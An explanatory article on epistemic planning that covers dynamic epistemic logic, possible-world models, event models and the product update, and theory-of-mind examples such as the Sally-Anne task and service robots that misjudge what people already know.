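# Epistemic planning: planning among agents with different knowledge and beliefs, and its use in robots that work with people

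## What epistemic planning is and why a robot would need it

Epistemic planning is the branch of automated planning that takes account of what agents know and believe, including what they believe about each other. The agents may be people, robots or other programs. An automated planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for actions that lead from the situation to the goal. In most planning problems, these all concern physical facts, such as where an object is or whether a door is open. In an epistemic planning problem, the situation can also include a woman not knowing where her glasses are, the actions can include telling her, and the goal can be for her to know.

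Much of the interest in epistemic planning comes from machines that assist people. *Epistemic Planning* (Baral, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) lists robots for disabled or elderly people among the most important applications, along with tutoring and dialogue systems, because these machines have to reason about the mental state of the person they help. The machine and the person usually share the same goals, but a patient with Alzheimer's disease may ask for something that would harm her.

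### Classical planning

Classical planning is the oldest and simplest kind. Suppose a robot r has to bring a human h her glasses. At the start, the glasses are in box 1, which is shut, and r's hand is empty. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before r can carry out the action, and an effect, which is what the action changes.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open box 1 | Box 1 is shut | Box 1 is open |
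| Take the glasses | Box 1 is open, the glasses are in it, r's hand is empty | r holds the glasses, and they are no longer in the box |
| Hand over the glasses | r holds the glasses | h holds the glasses, and r's hand is empty |

The goal is for h to hold the glasses, and the plan is to do the three actions in that order. No other order works, because each action achieves something the next one requires.

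*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) defines a planning domain as a set S of states, a set A of actions and a function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results from doing action a in state s. If the precondition of a fails in s, γ(s, a) is undefined. A planning problem adds an initial state s₀ and a set of goal states, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a goal state. In practice nobody lists every state in S, because even n parcels that can each be at the post office or at home give 2ⁿ states, which is more than a million for twenty parcels. Planners therefore work from compact descriptions of the actions, much like the table above, in languages such as STRIPS, and explore only the states they need.

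Classical planning also makes strong assumptions: the problem is finite, the planner can observe everything, every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the planner acts (Bolander and Andersen, 2011, *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*).

### What the classical picture leaves out

Now suppose there are two boxes and r does not know which one holds the glasses. The three-step plan no longer works, because r cannot tell whether the precondition for taking the glasses out of box 1 is true. Bolander gives a similar example, in which a father must collect a parcel from one of two post offices without knowing which one. The standard solution is to give the planner a set of possible states instead of a single state, and to treat whatever is true in all of them as known. Then r knows that the glasses are in box 1 or box 2, but not which. A good plan has r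 look into a box and choose its next step based on what it sees. Planners could do this long before the term "epistemic planning" was used.

But a set of possible states describes only the planner's own ignorance, not other people's. The father's parcel is a birthday present for his daughter, and he does not want her to find out. He can carry it past her in the hallway or bring it in while she is at school. Either way the parcel ends up in the house, so a classical planner does not distinguish between the two outcomes. They differ in what the daughter knows afterwards, and a classical state contains no information about that.

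Some goals concern knowledge directly. For example, h may only ask where her glasses are. If K_i means "agent i knows", r has succeeded once K_h(the glasses are in box 1) or K_h(the glasses are in box 2) is true, even if the glasses have not moved. Part of the father's goal is that his daughter does not know about the present, and someone planning a bluff in a card game may want an opponent to believe something false.

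Epistemic planning is the task of finding actions that reach a goal when the problem includes agents' knowledge and beliefs. Bolander describes it as the problem of getting from one's present state of knowledge to a desirable one. "Epistemic" strictly refers to knowledge, and logicians use "doxastic" for belief, but the field's name covers both.

### Knowledge, belief and the Sally-Anne story

In epistemic planning, an agent can know something only if it is true. If h knows that the glasses are in box 1, then they are in box 1. If she merely believes it, written B_h(the glasses are in box 1), they may be somewhere else. A false belief is one that does not match the facts or, when it is about another agent's belief, does not match what that agent really believes. "The robot believes that the human believes the glasses are in box 1" is a nested belief of depth two, because it contains "believes"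 twice.

Knowledge nests in the same way. If h watches r look into box 1 but cannot see inside it herself, she still does not know where her glasses are. But she knows that r knows, so she knows whom to ask.

The ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others is called theory of mind. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief tasks, which go back to work by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983. The best-known version has two characters, Sally and Anne, in a room with a basket and a box. Sally puts a marble in the basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, and to give it the child has to distinguish what she saw herself from what Sally saw. Bolander and Andersen note that children under four tend to answer as if Sally knew the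 marble was in the box.

Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe a harder variant in which Sally secretly watches through a window as Anne moves the marble. Both now know that the marble is in the box, but Anne falsely believes that Sally thinks it is in the basket, written B_Anne B_Sally(the marble is in the basket). Anne held the same belief in the original story, where it was true. It is false here only because Sally saw the move. Psychologists call this variant a second-order task and the original a first-order one.

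In 2011, Bolander and Andersen used another version of the first story, in which everyone, including Sally, is aware that Anne might move the marble after Sally leaves. Sally then knows that she doesn't know where the marble is, so she will search or ask. If she instead falsely believed it was still in the basket, she would go straight there without asking, and a robot would have to speak first to help her.

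### Robots that get it wrong

Dissing and Bolander motivate their work with a service robot that runs small errands in an office. An employee is looking for a stapler, and the robot knows that someone has moved it. Keeping quiet would be rude, but a robot that kept telling people where things were would be very annoying, since most of them already know or are not looking. The robot has to represent the employee's belief, B_e(the stapler is in its old place), where e is the employee, separately from its own belief about the stapler. Otherwise it can only announce everything or nothing, and either is wrong much of the time. It also needs some idea of what she is trying to do, or it will correct mistakes that do not matter to anyone.

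Even a robot that announced each move once, when it happened, would need a crude model of what people believe. Only the people within earshot would hear the announcement, so the robot would have to remember who heard what, and that record is such a model.

The glasses example comes from Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann's *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A human asks a service robot to help her find her glasses. The robot adopts the goal that she should know where they are, and plans to find them and then announce where they are. Meanwhile, she finds them herself and picks them up. The robot detects the glasses and goes on to the second step of its plan, announcing, "I found your glasses! They are in your hands!"

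The robot is right about where the glasses are, but it doesn't represent K_h(the glasses are in h's hands), which follows from the fact that she picked them up. With that in its model, it could have checked the goal, found it already true, and stopped. A special rule about objects in people's hands would not cover cases where she sees the glasses on a table across the room or a colleague tells her where they are, and the robot should stay silent then too.

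The TUG is a real delivery robot that carries supplies around hospitals. In 2009, the journalist Colin Barras reported in *New Scientist* on how staff in the United States had reacted to it. *Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2016) quotes some of the complaints. The robot spoke the same way whether its surroundings were quiet or busy. One person, who was on the phone, threatened to "kick you in your camera" if it announced its arrival again. Another, who made a point of standing aside for patients, found it insulting that the robot "just barrels right on".

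The repeated announcement is the same error as in the glasses story. After the first announcement, a staff member s knows that the robot has arrived, written K_s(the TUG has arrived), and a robot that represented this would have had no reason to repeat it. The other complaints are less clearly about knowledge or belief. Whether someone on the telephone can be interrupted depends on her attention and what she is busy with, which are part of theory of mind in the wide sense but are not beliefs about where anything is. And a robot with a perfect model of everyone's beliefs could still speed down the corridor unless someone also gave it the goal of being polite.

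The research behind the article gives another reason for caution. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010), Barras drew on an ethnographic study of a hospital delivery robot, and the manufacturer, Aethon, was using the findings to improve its design. That study, *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), found that staff on the medical units resisted the robot, while staff on the post-partum units, which look after mothers and newborn babies, accepted it. The robot understood people equally little on both, so its lack of social sense cannot be the whole explanation, and the way a ward works must matter a good deal.

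Hospitals still use the TUG, and some of its limits come from what the robot itself doesn't know. *CSIR* (2026), a paper on delivering items to people indoors, notes that the TUG and a similar robot, Moxi, need a fixed delivery location, but the nurse waiting for the item moves around. A robot that looks for her has to represent its own uncertainty about where she is. It also has to consider how sure the person who sent it was, since "They might be at" a place calls for a different search from "They're definitely at" it. If it treats the two alike, it will either waste time checking other rooms or rely too much on a guess.

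Most of these cases need only beliefs of depth one, and a programmer could cover them by keeping a separate list of beliefs for each person. Bolander and colleagues describe this as the typical approach in earlier planners for human-robot collaboration, but object that it cannot handle nested beliefs. In the window story, Sally's and Anne's lists would both show the marble in the box, and neither would include the story's only false belief, which is about what the other person believes. Dissing and Bolander grant that lists within lists could reach any fixed depth, but all the systems they surveyed represented only the first level.

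A household robot could meet such a case in a fairly ordinary situation. Suppose r saw someone move the glasses, and h knows they are missing but does not know that r saw this. She will not think to ask it. To see that it should volunteer the information, r has to represent h's belief about r's own knowledge, B_h(r does not know where the glasses are), and recognise that this belief is false. Cases of depth two are easy to find, but cases of depth five are harder, and the office, glasses and hospital stories are not evidence that a robot would need to handle them.

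### Planning for several agents without beliefs

A planning problem can involve several agents without being epistemic. Suppose r and h are clearing a dinner table. A planner can assign the plates to r and the cutlery to h, and order the steps so that they do not reach for the same cupboard at the same time. If both can see everything and follow the assignment, the planner does not need to represent what either of them believes.

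Now suppose r has moved the cutlery tray to another drawer while h was out of the room. Her next step is to put the forks away in the usual drawer, and this will fail unless she learns of the change. An epistemic planner can add a step in which r tells her, because this changes what she knows, and her part of the work depends on that knowledge. A planner that represents only physical facts treats telling h something as an action with no effect, so its shortest plans never include it.

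Baral and colleagues wanted test problems that were "truly epistemic", meaning that one could not easily disregard what the agents knew and didn't know. A rough test is to cross out every mention of knowledge and belief in the problem. If the same plans still solve it, the problem was only about dividing up the work.

### Where the field came from

Epistemic planning grew out of two fields, dynamic epistemic logic and automated planning. Dynamic epistemic logic, or DEL, describes how knowledge and belief change when events occur. Logicians had used it to analyse communication, and it could express exactly what each person learns from an event that only some of them notice. Automated planning had methods for searching through possible courses of action. In 2011, Bolander and Andersen combined the two by using DEL's descriptions of events as a planner's actions, and they gave the approach its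 name. Seminars followed in 2014 and 2017 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Baral and colleagues organised the second and brought in a third group, from knowledge representation, who specialised in theories of action and change. The three groups had worked largely separately, and epistemic planning still lacked the shared benchmark problems that other planning researchers already had. One working group set out to list ten, hoping that this would lead to competitions. A competition for epistemic planners was held in 2026.

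## Describing who knows what at the start

A planner needs a description of the starting situation before it can search for a plan. For a classical planner, a list of facts is enough. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026), the official guideline to the 2026 competition's input language (EPDDL), uses an epistemic state instead. This state covers the facts, what each agent knows or believes about them, and what the agents know or believe about each other.

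An epistemic state is built from possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way the facts could be. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that a person knows something if it is true in every world that her information leaves open, and the formal definition follows this idea closely. An epistemic state has four parts:

- W is a finite, non-empty set of possible worlds.
- R gives each agent i a set of arrows between worlds, R_i, known as i's accessibility relation. An arrow from w to v means that if w were the actual world, i would consider v possible.
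- L labels each world with the basic facts that are true there.
- W_d is the set of designated worlds, the one or ones that may be actual.

In Bolander and colleagues' glasses example, r and h both know that the glasses are in one of two boxes, but neither knows which. Here, box1 means "the glasses are in box 1" and box2 means "the glasses are in box 2".

| World | Fact | r's arrows lead to | h's arrows lead to |
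|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | box1 | w₁ and w₂ | w₁ and w₂ |
| w₂ | box2 | w₁ and w₂ | w₁ and w₂ |

Both worlds are designated, because r is doing the planning and either could be the actual one.

### Checking a sentence

A basic fact is true at a world if it is in the world's label. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) work as usual. K_i φ ("agent i knows φ") is true at w if φ is true at every world that i's arrows reach from w. B_i φ ("agent i believes φ") follows the same rule, but with arrows to the worlds that i's beliefs allow. A sentence is true in the whole state if it is true at every designated world.

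The sentence K_r(box1 ∨ box2) means that r knows the glasses are in one of the boxes. It is true at both worlds, because r's arrows from either world lead to w₁ and w₂, and box1 ∨ box2 is true at each of them.

In either world, r does not know that they are in box 1, because one of r's arrows leads to w₂, where box1 is false. So K_r(box1) is false.

The formula K_h ¬K_r(box1) means that h knows that r doesn't know that box1 is true. Checking it at w₁ starts with the outer operator, K_h. From w₁, h's arrows lead to w₁ and w₂, so ¬K_r(box1) has to be true at both. It is, because from each of these worlds one of r's arrows leads to w₂, where box1 is false. The formula is therefore true at w₁, and the same check shows that it is true at w₂.

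Each nested K or B in a sentence adds one step along the arrows. K_h K_r φ is true if φ holds in every world reachable by following one of h's arrows and then one of r's. The same method works for deeper nesting, so a sentence of depth five takes five steps.

### Why ruled-out worlds stay in the model

Suppose r has now looked into box 1 while h watched, and the glasses were there. The model must still include w₂, even though r has ruled it out, because h has not seen inside the box. If w₂ were deleted, h would have only w₁ left, and in the model she would know where her glasses are.

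The correct change removes r's arrows between w₁ and w₂ but keeps r's arrow from each world to itself and all of h's arrows. At w₁, K_r(box1) is now true and K_h(box1) is still false. The formula K_h(K_r(box1) ∨ K_r(box2)) is also true, because r knows the answer in both of the worlds h considers possible. r's arrow from w₂ to itself describes what r would know in w₂, which r can already exclude. The model needs this arrow because h cannot exclude w₂ and reasons about what r would know there.

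Burigana and Fabiano give a larger example with three cameras and four blocks arranged in three columns. One block is hidden under another, and in the actual world it is in the left column. The overhead camera sees only the top block of each column, so three worlds are possible for it, one for each column the hidden block could be in. The left camera also sees all of the left column, so it knows where the block is. The right camera sees all of the right column and finds no hidden block there, so for it the block could be in either of the other two columns.

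The left camera's only arrow from the actual world is a loop, but it also has arrows between the other two worlds. If the block were in the middle or right column, the left camera would see that it was not on the left but could not tell which of the other two columns it was in. The overhead camera cannot rule this out, so it does not know whether the left camera knows where the block is. If the modeller deleted the two worlds that the left camera has ruled out, all three cameras would know where the block was.

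Sometimes a model even needs two worlds with identical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example that carries over to the glasses. Suppose r and h both know that the glasses are in box 1, but h does not know that r knows. This takes three worlds, with u₁ as the actual one:

| World | Fact | r's arrows lead to | h's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
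| u₁ | box1 | u₁ | u₁ and u₂ |
| u₂ | box1 | u₂ and u₃ | u₁ and u₂ |
| u₃ | box2 | u₂ and u₃ | u₃ |

The glasses are in the same place in u₁ and u₂, but r is sure they are in box 1 only in u₁. Deleting u₁ and treating u₂ as actual would take away r's knowledge. So a modeller can't work out how many worlds to include by counting the combinations of facts. For any fixed limit on the number of worlds, some sentence about knowledge of knowledge can only be modelled with more.

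### Knowledge or belief

The rules for K_i and B_i look alike, but the modeller allows different patterns of arrows for each. Logicians describe this difference with a few principles, each corresponding to a condition on the arrows. The principles are written with K_i in the table, but they can be read with B_i too.

| Principle | Formula | Condition on i's arrows | Knowledge (S5) | Belief (KD45) |
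|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, truth | K_i φ → φ | Every world has an arrow to itself | Yes | No |
| D, consistency | K_i φ → ¬K_i ¬φ | Every world has at least one arrow leaving it | Yes, follows from T | Yes |
| 4, positive introspection | K_i φ → K_i K_i φ | If arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, one leads from w to u | Yes | Yes |
| 5, negative introspection | ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ | If arrows lead from w to v and from w to u, one leads from v to u | Yes | Yes |

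S5 and KD45 are the standard names for the two packages. Under S5, an agent's arrows divide the worlds into separate groups. Each world has arrows to every world in its group, including itself, and to none outside it. The agent therefore always considers the actual world possible, so it cannot know anything false. Under KD45, the arrows from a world still lead to such a group, but the world itself may be outside it.

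An agent with a false belief does not consider the actual world possible. After Anne has moved the marble, let m₁ be the actual world, with the marble in the box, and m₂ a world with the marble in the basket. At m₁, Anne's only arrow leads back to m₁ and Sally's only arrow leads to m₂. At m₂, both agents' arrows lead back to m₂. Then B_Sally(the marble is in the basket) is true at m₁, although the belief is false there. B_Anne B_Sally(the marble is in the basket) is also true at m₁, so Anne is aware of Sally's mistake. S5 would require Sally to have a loop at m₁ too, and she would then consider both places possible, which would make her unsure where the marble is rather than mistaken.

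If Sally secretly watches through the window, the model needs one more world, m₀, which becomes the actual world. The marble is in the box there too. Sally's arrow from m₀ loops back to m₀, so she believes the truth. Anne's arrow leads from m₀ to m₁, the old situation in which Sally was fooled. Sally's arrow then leads from m₁ to m₂, so Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

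Bolander and colleagues' glasses planner uses only S5 arrows. It can represent h not knowing where her glasses are, but not h wrongly believing that they are somewhere else. This is a serious restriction for a robot that helps people, and S5 can be hard to maintain even when everyone starts out well informed. In Burigana and Fabiano's blocks example, a single move that the other agents do not notice turns an S5 state into a KD45 one.

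A modeller can also give each agent two sets of arrows, one for knowledge and one for belief, but four plausible principles together imply that believing and knowing are the same. The principles are that agents know when they do not know something (negative introspection), that their beliefs are consistent, that they believe whatever they know, and that they believe they know whatever they believe. Suppose agent i believes φ, and so believes that it knows φ. If it did not know φ, it would know that it did not, and would therefore believe that it did not. This would contradict its belief that it does know φ, and its beliefs are consistent, so i must know φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dropping any one of the four principles avoids this result.

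Negative introspection about knowledge is the natural principle to drop. Sally doesn't know that the marble is in the basket, because it isn't there, but she is unaware that she doesn't know. Hintikka rejected the principle in 1962 for other reasons. EPDDL avoids the problem by giving each agent a single set of arrows, which the modeller can read as either knowledge or belief.

### Common knowledge

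Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No finite sentence built from K_i alone can express this, so logicians add an operator C. C φ is true at a world w if φ is true at every world that can be reached from w by following any number of arrows, which may belong to different agents in the group.

In the two-world glasses example, it is common knowledge that the glasses are in one of the boxes, because this is true in every world. In the three-world example, both agents know that the glasses are in box 1. This is not common knowledge, however, because one of h's arrows leads from u₁ to u₂, and one of r's arrows leads from u₂ to u₃, where the glasses are in box 2.

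The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class where every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one of the students says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge.

This can change what people do, even if the announcement tells nobody a new fact. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, some diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and none can see her own. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Suppose two diners are messy. Each can see the other, so both already knew that someone was messy. But each thinks her own face might be clean. If it were, the other would see no messy face, realise from the announcement that the sauce must be on her own, and wipe it at the first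 ring. When neither does, each works out that she is messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have inferred anything from the other not wiping her face.

### Whose view the state describes

The choice of designated worlds determines whose point of view the state represents. A state with one designated world is global and describes the situation from the view of a modeller who knows which world is actual. A state is local to agent i if i's arrows from designated worlds lead only to designated worlds, so that every world i considers possible is designated. A robot has to plan from a local state because it has no access to the global one.

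The perspective shift turns one into the other. Shifting a state s to agent i gives a state sⁱ with the same worlds, arrows and labels, but its designated worlds are exactly those that i's arrows reach from the designated worlds of s, {v : w R_i v for some w in W_d}. A sentence φ is true in sⁱ exactly when K_i φ (or B_i φ, if the arrows represent belief) is true in s.

Suppose a modeller knows that the glasses are in box 1 and designates only w₁, so box1 is true in this global state. Before anyone has looked, shifting to r's view designates both w₁ and w₂, and box1 is no longer true because r does not know it. After r has looked, r's only arrow from w₁ leads back to w₁, so the shift designates w₁ alone. In r's view, box1 is now true, and so is ¬K_h(box1). Both facts matter to a robot deciding whether to speak. Shifting again, from r's view to h's, designates both worlds and gives h's view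 as r understands it.

When an agent has a false belief, shifting to its perspective can lose the actual world. In the Sally-Anne state, shifting from m₁ to Sally designates only m₂, which is the right state for predicting that she will go to the basket. But no arrow leads from m₂ back to m₁, so no further shift can recover where the marble really is. A robot that takes Sally's view therefore has to keep a copy of its own view.

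A state can have several designated worlds even if the agent will be able to tell them apart once it reaches that state. Suppose r is planning to look into box 1. It cannot predict what it will find, so the state it computes for after the look has both w₁ and w₂ designated. But r has no arrow between them, because by then it will know which one it is in. Bolander calls this plan-time uncertainty, and calls uncertainty that persists when the agent carries out the plan run-time uncertainty. A plain set of possible states cannot express this difference, which a planner needs to work out that looking is useful.

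### Two mistakes in building the state

A modeller can leave out a world by mistake. Suppose the glasses are on the windowsill, but the model contains only w₁ and w₂. "The glasses are in one of the boxes" is then true in every world, so r is sure of it and it is common knowledge. Whenever the modeller omits a possibility, every agent is certain that it is false, and certain that the others are certain too. The mistake can show in the plan, which has too few looking steps. For example, if w₂ were also missing, r would go straight to box 1. Otherwise the mistake shows when r carries out the plan, finds both boxes empty, and has no world left that fits what it has seen.

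The other mistake is to treat the robot's information as if everyone had it. Suppose r watched Anne move the marble, and the modeller removes every world that r has ruled out. Only m₁ is left. Sally's beliefs must be consistent, so she needs at least one arrow leaving m₁, and it can only lead back to m₁. She therefore believes that the marble is in the box, and every other belief in the model is also true. A robot with this model would have no reason to tell Sally anything. The Sally-Anne test quickly exposes this mistake, because the model gives the same wrong answer as young children do. If a story contains a false belief but every belief in the model is true, the model is missing worlds.

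### Agents who draw every conclusion

Even in a carefully built epistemic state, agents reason better than people do. If φ is true in every world that agent i considers possible, then so is everything that follows logically from φ. So i knows or believes all the consequences of what it knows or believes, however hard they are to work out. Philosophers call this logical omniscience.

Assuming that people draw every conclusion that follows from what they know causes few problems with two boxes. Someone who knows that the glasses are in one of them, and learns that they are not in box 1, will think of box 2. But if a robot gave h six separate clues that together settle where her glasses are, the goal would be reached in the robot's model even if she were still working out the answer. The barbecue example depends on the same assumption. With ten messy diners, the theory predicts that all of them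 will sit still for nine rings and reach for their napkins at the tenth, which real people probably wouldn't do.

Hintikka conceded in 1962 that someone who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q". One response is to read K_i as implicit knowledge, meaning what follows from a person's information whether or not she has worked it out. This makes the logic correct, but a robot needs to predict what h will do, which depends on what she has worked out. Hintikka later suggested adding impossible worlds, which contain contradictions that the agent has failed to notice. If one of h's arrows leads to a world where p is true and its consequence q is not, she can know p without knowing q. The modeller then has to decide which contradictions h would miss.

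Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that two of Hintikka's responses fail. He finds that a third response, by the logician Max Cresswell, can avoid some of its bad consequences, but then amounts to treating knowledge as a collection of sentences. Such a collection can contain p and leave out q, and it doesn't help a planner predict which conclusions a person will draw unless someone adds rules for that.

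Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind*, start from how people might actually keep track of each other's beliefs. They object that a standard epistemic state has to contain every alternative that every agent considers possible, which is probably more than a real person can keep in mind. Their model is a timeline that records only where each object was and who could see whom and what. To find out where Sally believes the marble is, one goes back to the last moment when she saw it. To find out where Anne believes that Sally believes it is, one goes back to the last moment when Anne saw Sally and Sally saw the marble. Since beliefs are worked out only when a question is asked, one can count how many past moments a person would have to remember to answer it. This offers an explanation of why people find more deeply nested beliefs harder to work out.

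The tradeoff is that their system's language can express much less. A belief is always about one object being in one definite state, such as the marble being in the basket. The language cannot express the belief that the glasses are in box 1 or box 2, which r and h hold at the start.

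## Describing actions by what they change and who notices

An epistemic state describes a single moment, so to plan, a robot also has to predict the state that each possible action would lead to. The physical effects are usually easier to predict than the changes in what each agent knows or believes. When r looks into box 1, nothing moves, but r learns whether the glasses are there, h learns something about r if she is watching, and a colleague in the next room learns nothing.

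Dynamic epistemic logic describes all of this with an event model, which the logicians Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced in 1998. An event is one way the action could turn out. In Burigana and Fabiano's definition, an action has five parts:

- E is a finite, non-empty set of events.
- Q gives each agent i a set of arrows between events, Q_i. An arrow from e to f means that if e were happening, i would consider it possible that f was happening.
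- pre gives each event e a precondition, a formula pre(e) that must be true in a world for e to happen there.
- post gives each event e and basic fact p a postcondition, a formula post(e, p). After the event, p is true exactly if post(e, p) was true before it.
- E_d is the set of designated events, the one or ones that may really be happening.

To make p true, the modeller sets post(e, p) to ⊤, a formula that is always true, and to make p false, the modeller sets it to ⊥, which is always false. If the event doesn't change p, post(e, p) is p itself. If p means "the light is on" and the event is flipping the light switch, post(e, p) is ¬p.

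Preconditions can include what an agent knows. If r is to tell h that the glasses are in box 1, the natural precondition is K_r(box1) rather than just box1. Otherwise a planner could have r announce something that is true but that r does not know.

### The product update

The product update combines an epistemic state s with an action a to give the next state, written s ⊗ a. It has four steps:

1. Pair each world with each event that could happen in it: W′ = {(w, e) : pre(e) is true at w}.
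2. Draw an arrow for agent i from (w, e) to (v, f) if i considered v possible at w and considers f possible at e: (w, e) R′_i (v, f) if and only if w R_i v and e Q_i f.
3. Use the postconditions to work out the facts in each new world: p is in L′(w, e) if and only if post(e, p) is true at w.
4. Designate a pair if its world and its event were both designated: W′_d = {(w, e) in W′ : w is in W_d and e is in E_d}.

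An action is applicable in a state only if every designated world has at least one designated event that can happen there. Suppose r has not yet looked for the glasses. Taking them out of box 1 has only one event, whose precondition includes box1, so that event cannot happen in w₂. Since w₂ is designated, the action is not yet applicable. Looking into box 1 is applicable because it has one event for finding the glasses and another for not finding them.

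### The robot looks into box 1

Let e₁ be the event in which r sees the glasses in box 1, with precondition box1, and e₂ the event in which r sees that they are not there, with precondition ¬box1. Neither event changes any facts. r can tell the two apart, so its only arrows are a loop at each event. h is watching from across the room and cannot see into the box, so her arrows lead from each event to both events. Both events are designated because r cannot predict which one will happen.

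The starting state has two worlds, so there are four pairs to check:

| Pair | Is the precondition true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (w₁, e₁) | Yes, the glasses are in box 1 | Kept |
| (w₁, e₂) | No | Dropped |
| (w₂, e₁) | No | Dropped |
| (w₂, e₂) | Yes, the glasses are not in box 1 | Kept |

Two pairs remain, (w₁, e₁) and (w₂, e₂), and these are the new worlds. Before the look, both r and h had an arrow from w₁ to w₂. r has no arrow from e₁ to e₂, so it has none from (w₁, e₁) to (w₂, e₂). h does have an arrow from e₁ to e₂, so she gets an arrow between the new worlds.

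The update produces the state that the modeller previously had to build by hand. If the glasses are in box 1, r now knows it and h does not, though she knows that r knows where they are.

### Anne moves the marble

The model of the Sally-Anne story starts with a single world w, in which the marble is in the basket, Sally is out of the room, and both women believe the truth. The action of moving the marble unseen has two events. The event m, the only designated one, moves the marble from the basket to the box. The null event n has precondition ⊤ and changes no facts.

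Anne can tell m and n apart, so she has a loop at each. Sally has an arrow from m to n, because while Anne moves the marble, Sally thinks nothing is happening. Sally also has a loop at n.

Pairing the one world with each of the two events gives two pairs, and both are kept. The marble is in the box in (w, m), which is the actual world, and still in the basket in (w, n). Sally has an arrow from w to itself and one from m to n, so she has an arrow from (w, m) to (w, n). This is the false-belief state described earlier, with (w, m) as m₁ and (w, n) as m₂.

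Bolander runs the whole story this way, with one action for each step:

| Step | Events | Worlds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | One: Sally is in the room, holding the marble |
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | 1 | One: Sally is in the room, the marble is in the basket |
| Sally leaves | 1 | One: Sally is out, the marble is in the basket |
| Anne moves the marble | 2 | Two: Sally is out in both, the marble is in the box in the actual world and in the basket in the other |
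| Sally returns | 1 | Two: as before, with Sally back in the room in both |

A program that computes the last state and checks where Sally believes the marble is will answer "in the basket" and pass the test.

### Who observes what

Burigana and Fabiano sort actions by how much each agent observes. Their name for the mixed kind is "quasi-private".

| Kind | Who notices what | Arrows between events |
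|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone sees exactly what happens | Everyone has only loops |
| Semi-private | Some see the outcome, and the rest know only that the action is taking place | Observers have only loops, and the rest have arrows between all events |
| Private | Some see the outcome, and the rest think nothing is happening | Observers have only loops, and the arrows of the rest all lead to the null event |
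| Mixed | Some see the outcome, some know only that the action is taking place, and some think nothing is happening | All three patterns |

A glance is usually semi-private, as when h watches r look into the box. If a colleague c is on the phone and doesn't notice, the action becomes mixed and also needs the null event. Suppose c knows as little about the glasses as r and h did at the start. Combining the two worlds with the three events gives six pairs, of which four remain. Two are the pairs from before, and the other two are the old worlds, each paired with the null event. All of c's arrows lead to the worlds formed with the null event, where r has not looked. So c believes that r does not know where the glasses are, which is now false.

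Speech is public if everyone hears it and can see that the others hear it. Public speech produces common knowledge, which is a strong assumption in a noisy office. If r speaks to h while c is out, the action is private, and c still believes that h is looking for her glasses. A robot that treats every remark as public will assume that c heard and never tell her, while one that treats every remark as private will repeat itself to people who were listening, as the hospital robot did. If c sees r whisper to h but can't make out the words, the action is semi-private, and the modeller has to add events for the other things r might have said.

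An unseen move is private if the absent person has no idea that it might happen. If Sally suspects that Anne might move the marble, her arrows should lead from each of m and n to both events. The update still gives two worlds, but Sally considers both possible, so she is unsure rather than mistaken, and will search or ask. The physical action is the same in both cases, but whether the robot should speak up first depends on which arrows the modeller chose.

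### When Sally hears the truth

Now suppose r tells Sally that the marble is in the box. This is a public announcement with one event, whose precondition is that the marble is in the box. The update keeps (w, m), where this is true, and drops (w, n), where it is false. But (w, n) was the only world Sally considered possible, so she has no arrows left.

B_Sally φ is true if φ is true in every world her arrows lead to. If she has no arrows, this holds for every φ, because there is no world where φ could be false. Sally then "believes" that the marble is in the box, that it is in the basket, and that two plus two is five. The same would happen if she looked into the box herself.

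This error can make a planner report success wrongly. If the goal is B_Sally(the marble is in the box), the planner counts it as reached, as it would any other goal about what Sally believes. If the goal also requires that she no longer believe the marble is in the basket, no sequence of actions can reach it once she has lost her arrows, because the product update gives an agent an arrow only where she had one before.

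A planner that uses only S5 arrows avoids the problem, because every agent considers the actual world possible and a true announcement never removes that world. But such a planner cannot represent Sally's false belief.

### Ranking worlds by plausibility

The classic fix is to model belief by having each agent rank the worlds from most to least plausible, rather than rule worlds out. B_i φ then means that φ is true in all the worlds i finds most plausible. Before r speaks, Sally ranks the basket world above the box world but rules out neither.

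Each agent also ranks events by plausibility. After an update, (w, e) is at least as plausible as (v, f) if e is strictly more plausible than f, or if e and f are equally plausible and w was at least as plausible as v. The new information takes priority, and the old ranking only breaks ties. When r tells Sally that the marble is in the box, she finds the event in which this is true more plausible than the one in which it isn't. The box world becomes the most plausible, so she believes the truth, but she still keeps the other world as a less plausible possibility. However, the modeller has to decide in advance how each agent ranks every world that agent might later need to fall back on.

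Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, prove that no event model with a plausibility ranking can produce the effect of a more cautious remark. Suppose Alice believes that she locked her office door, and becomes undecided when Bob tells her that it might be open. Before the remark, the locked-door world is strictly more plausible to her than the open-door world. Afterward, the two should be equally plausible.

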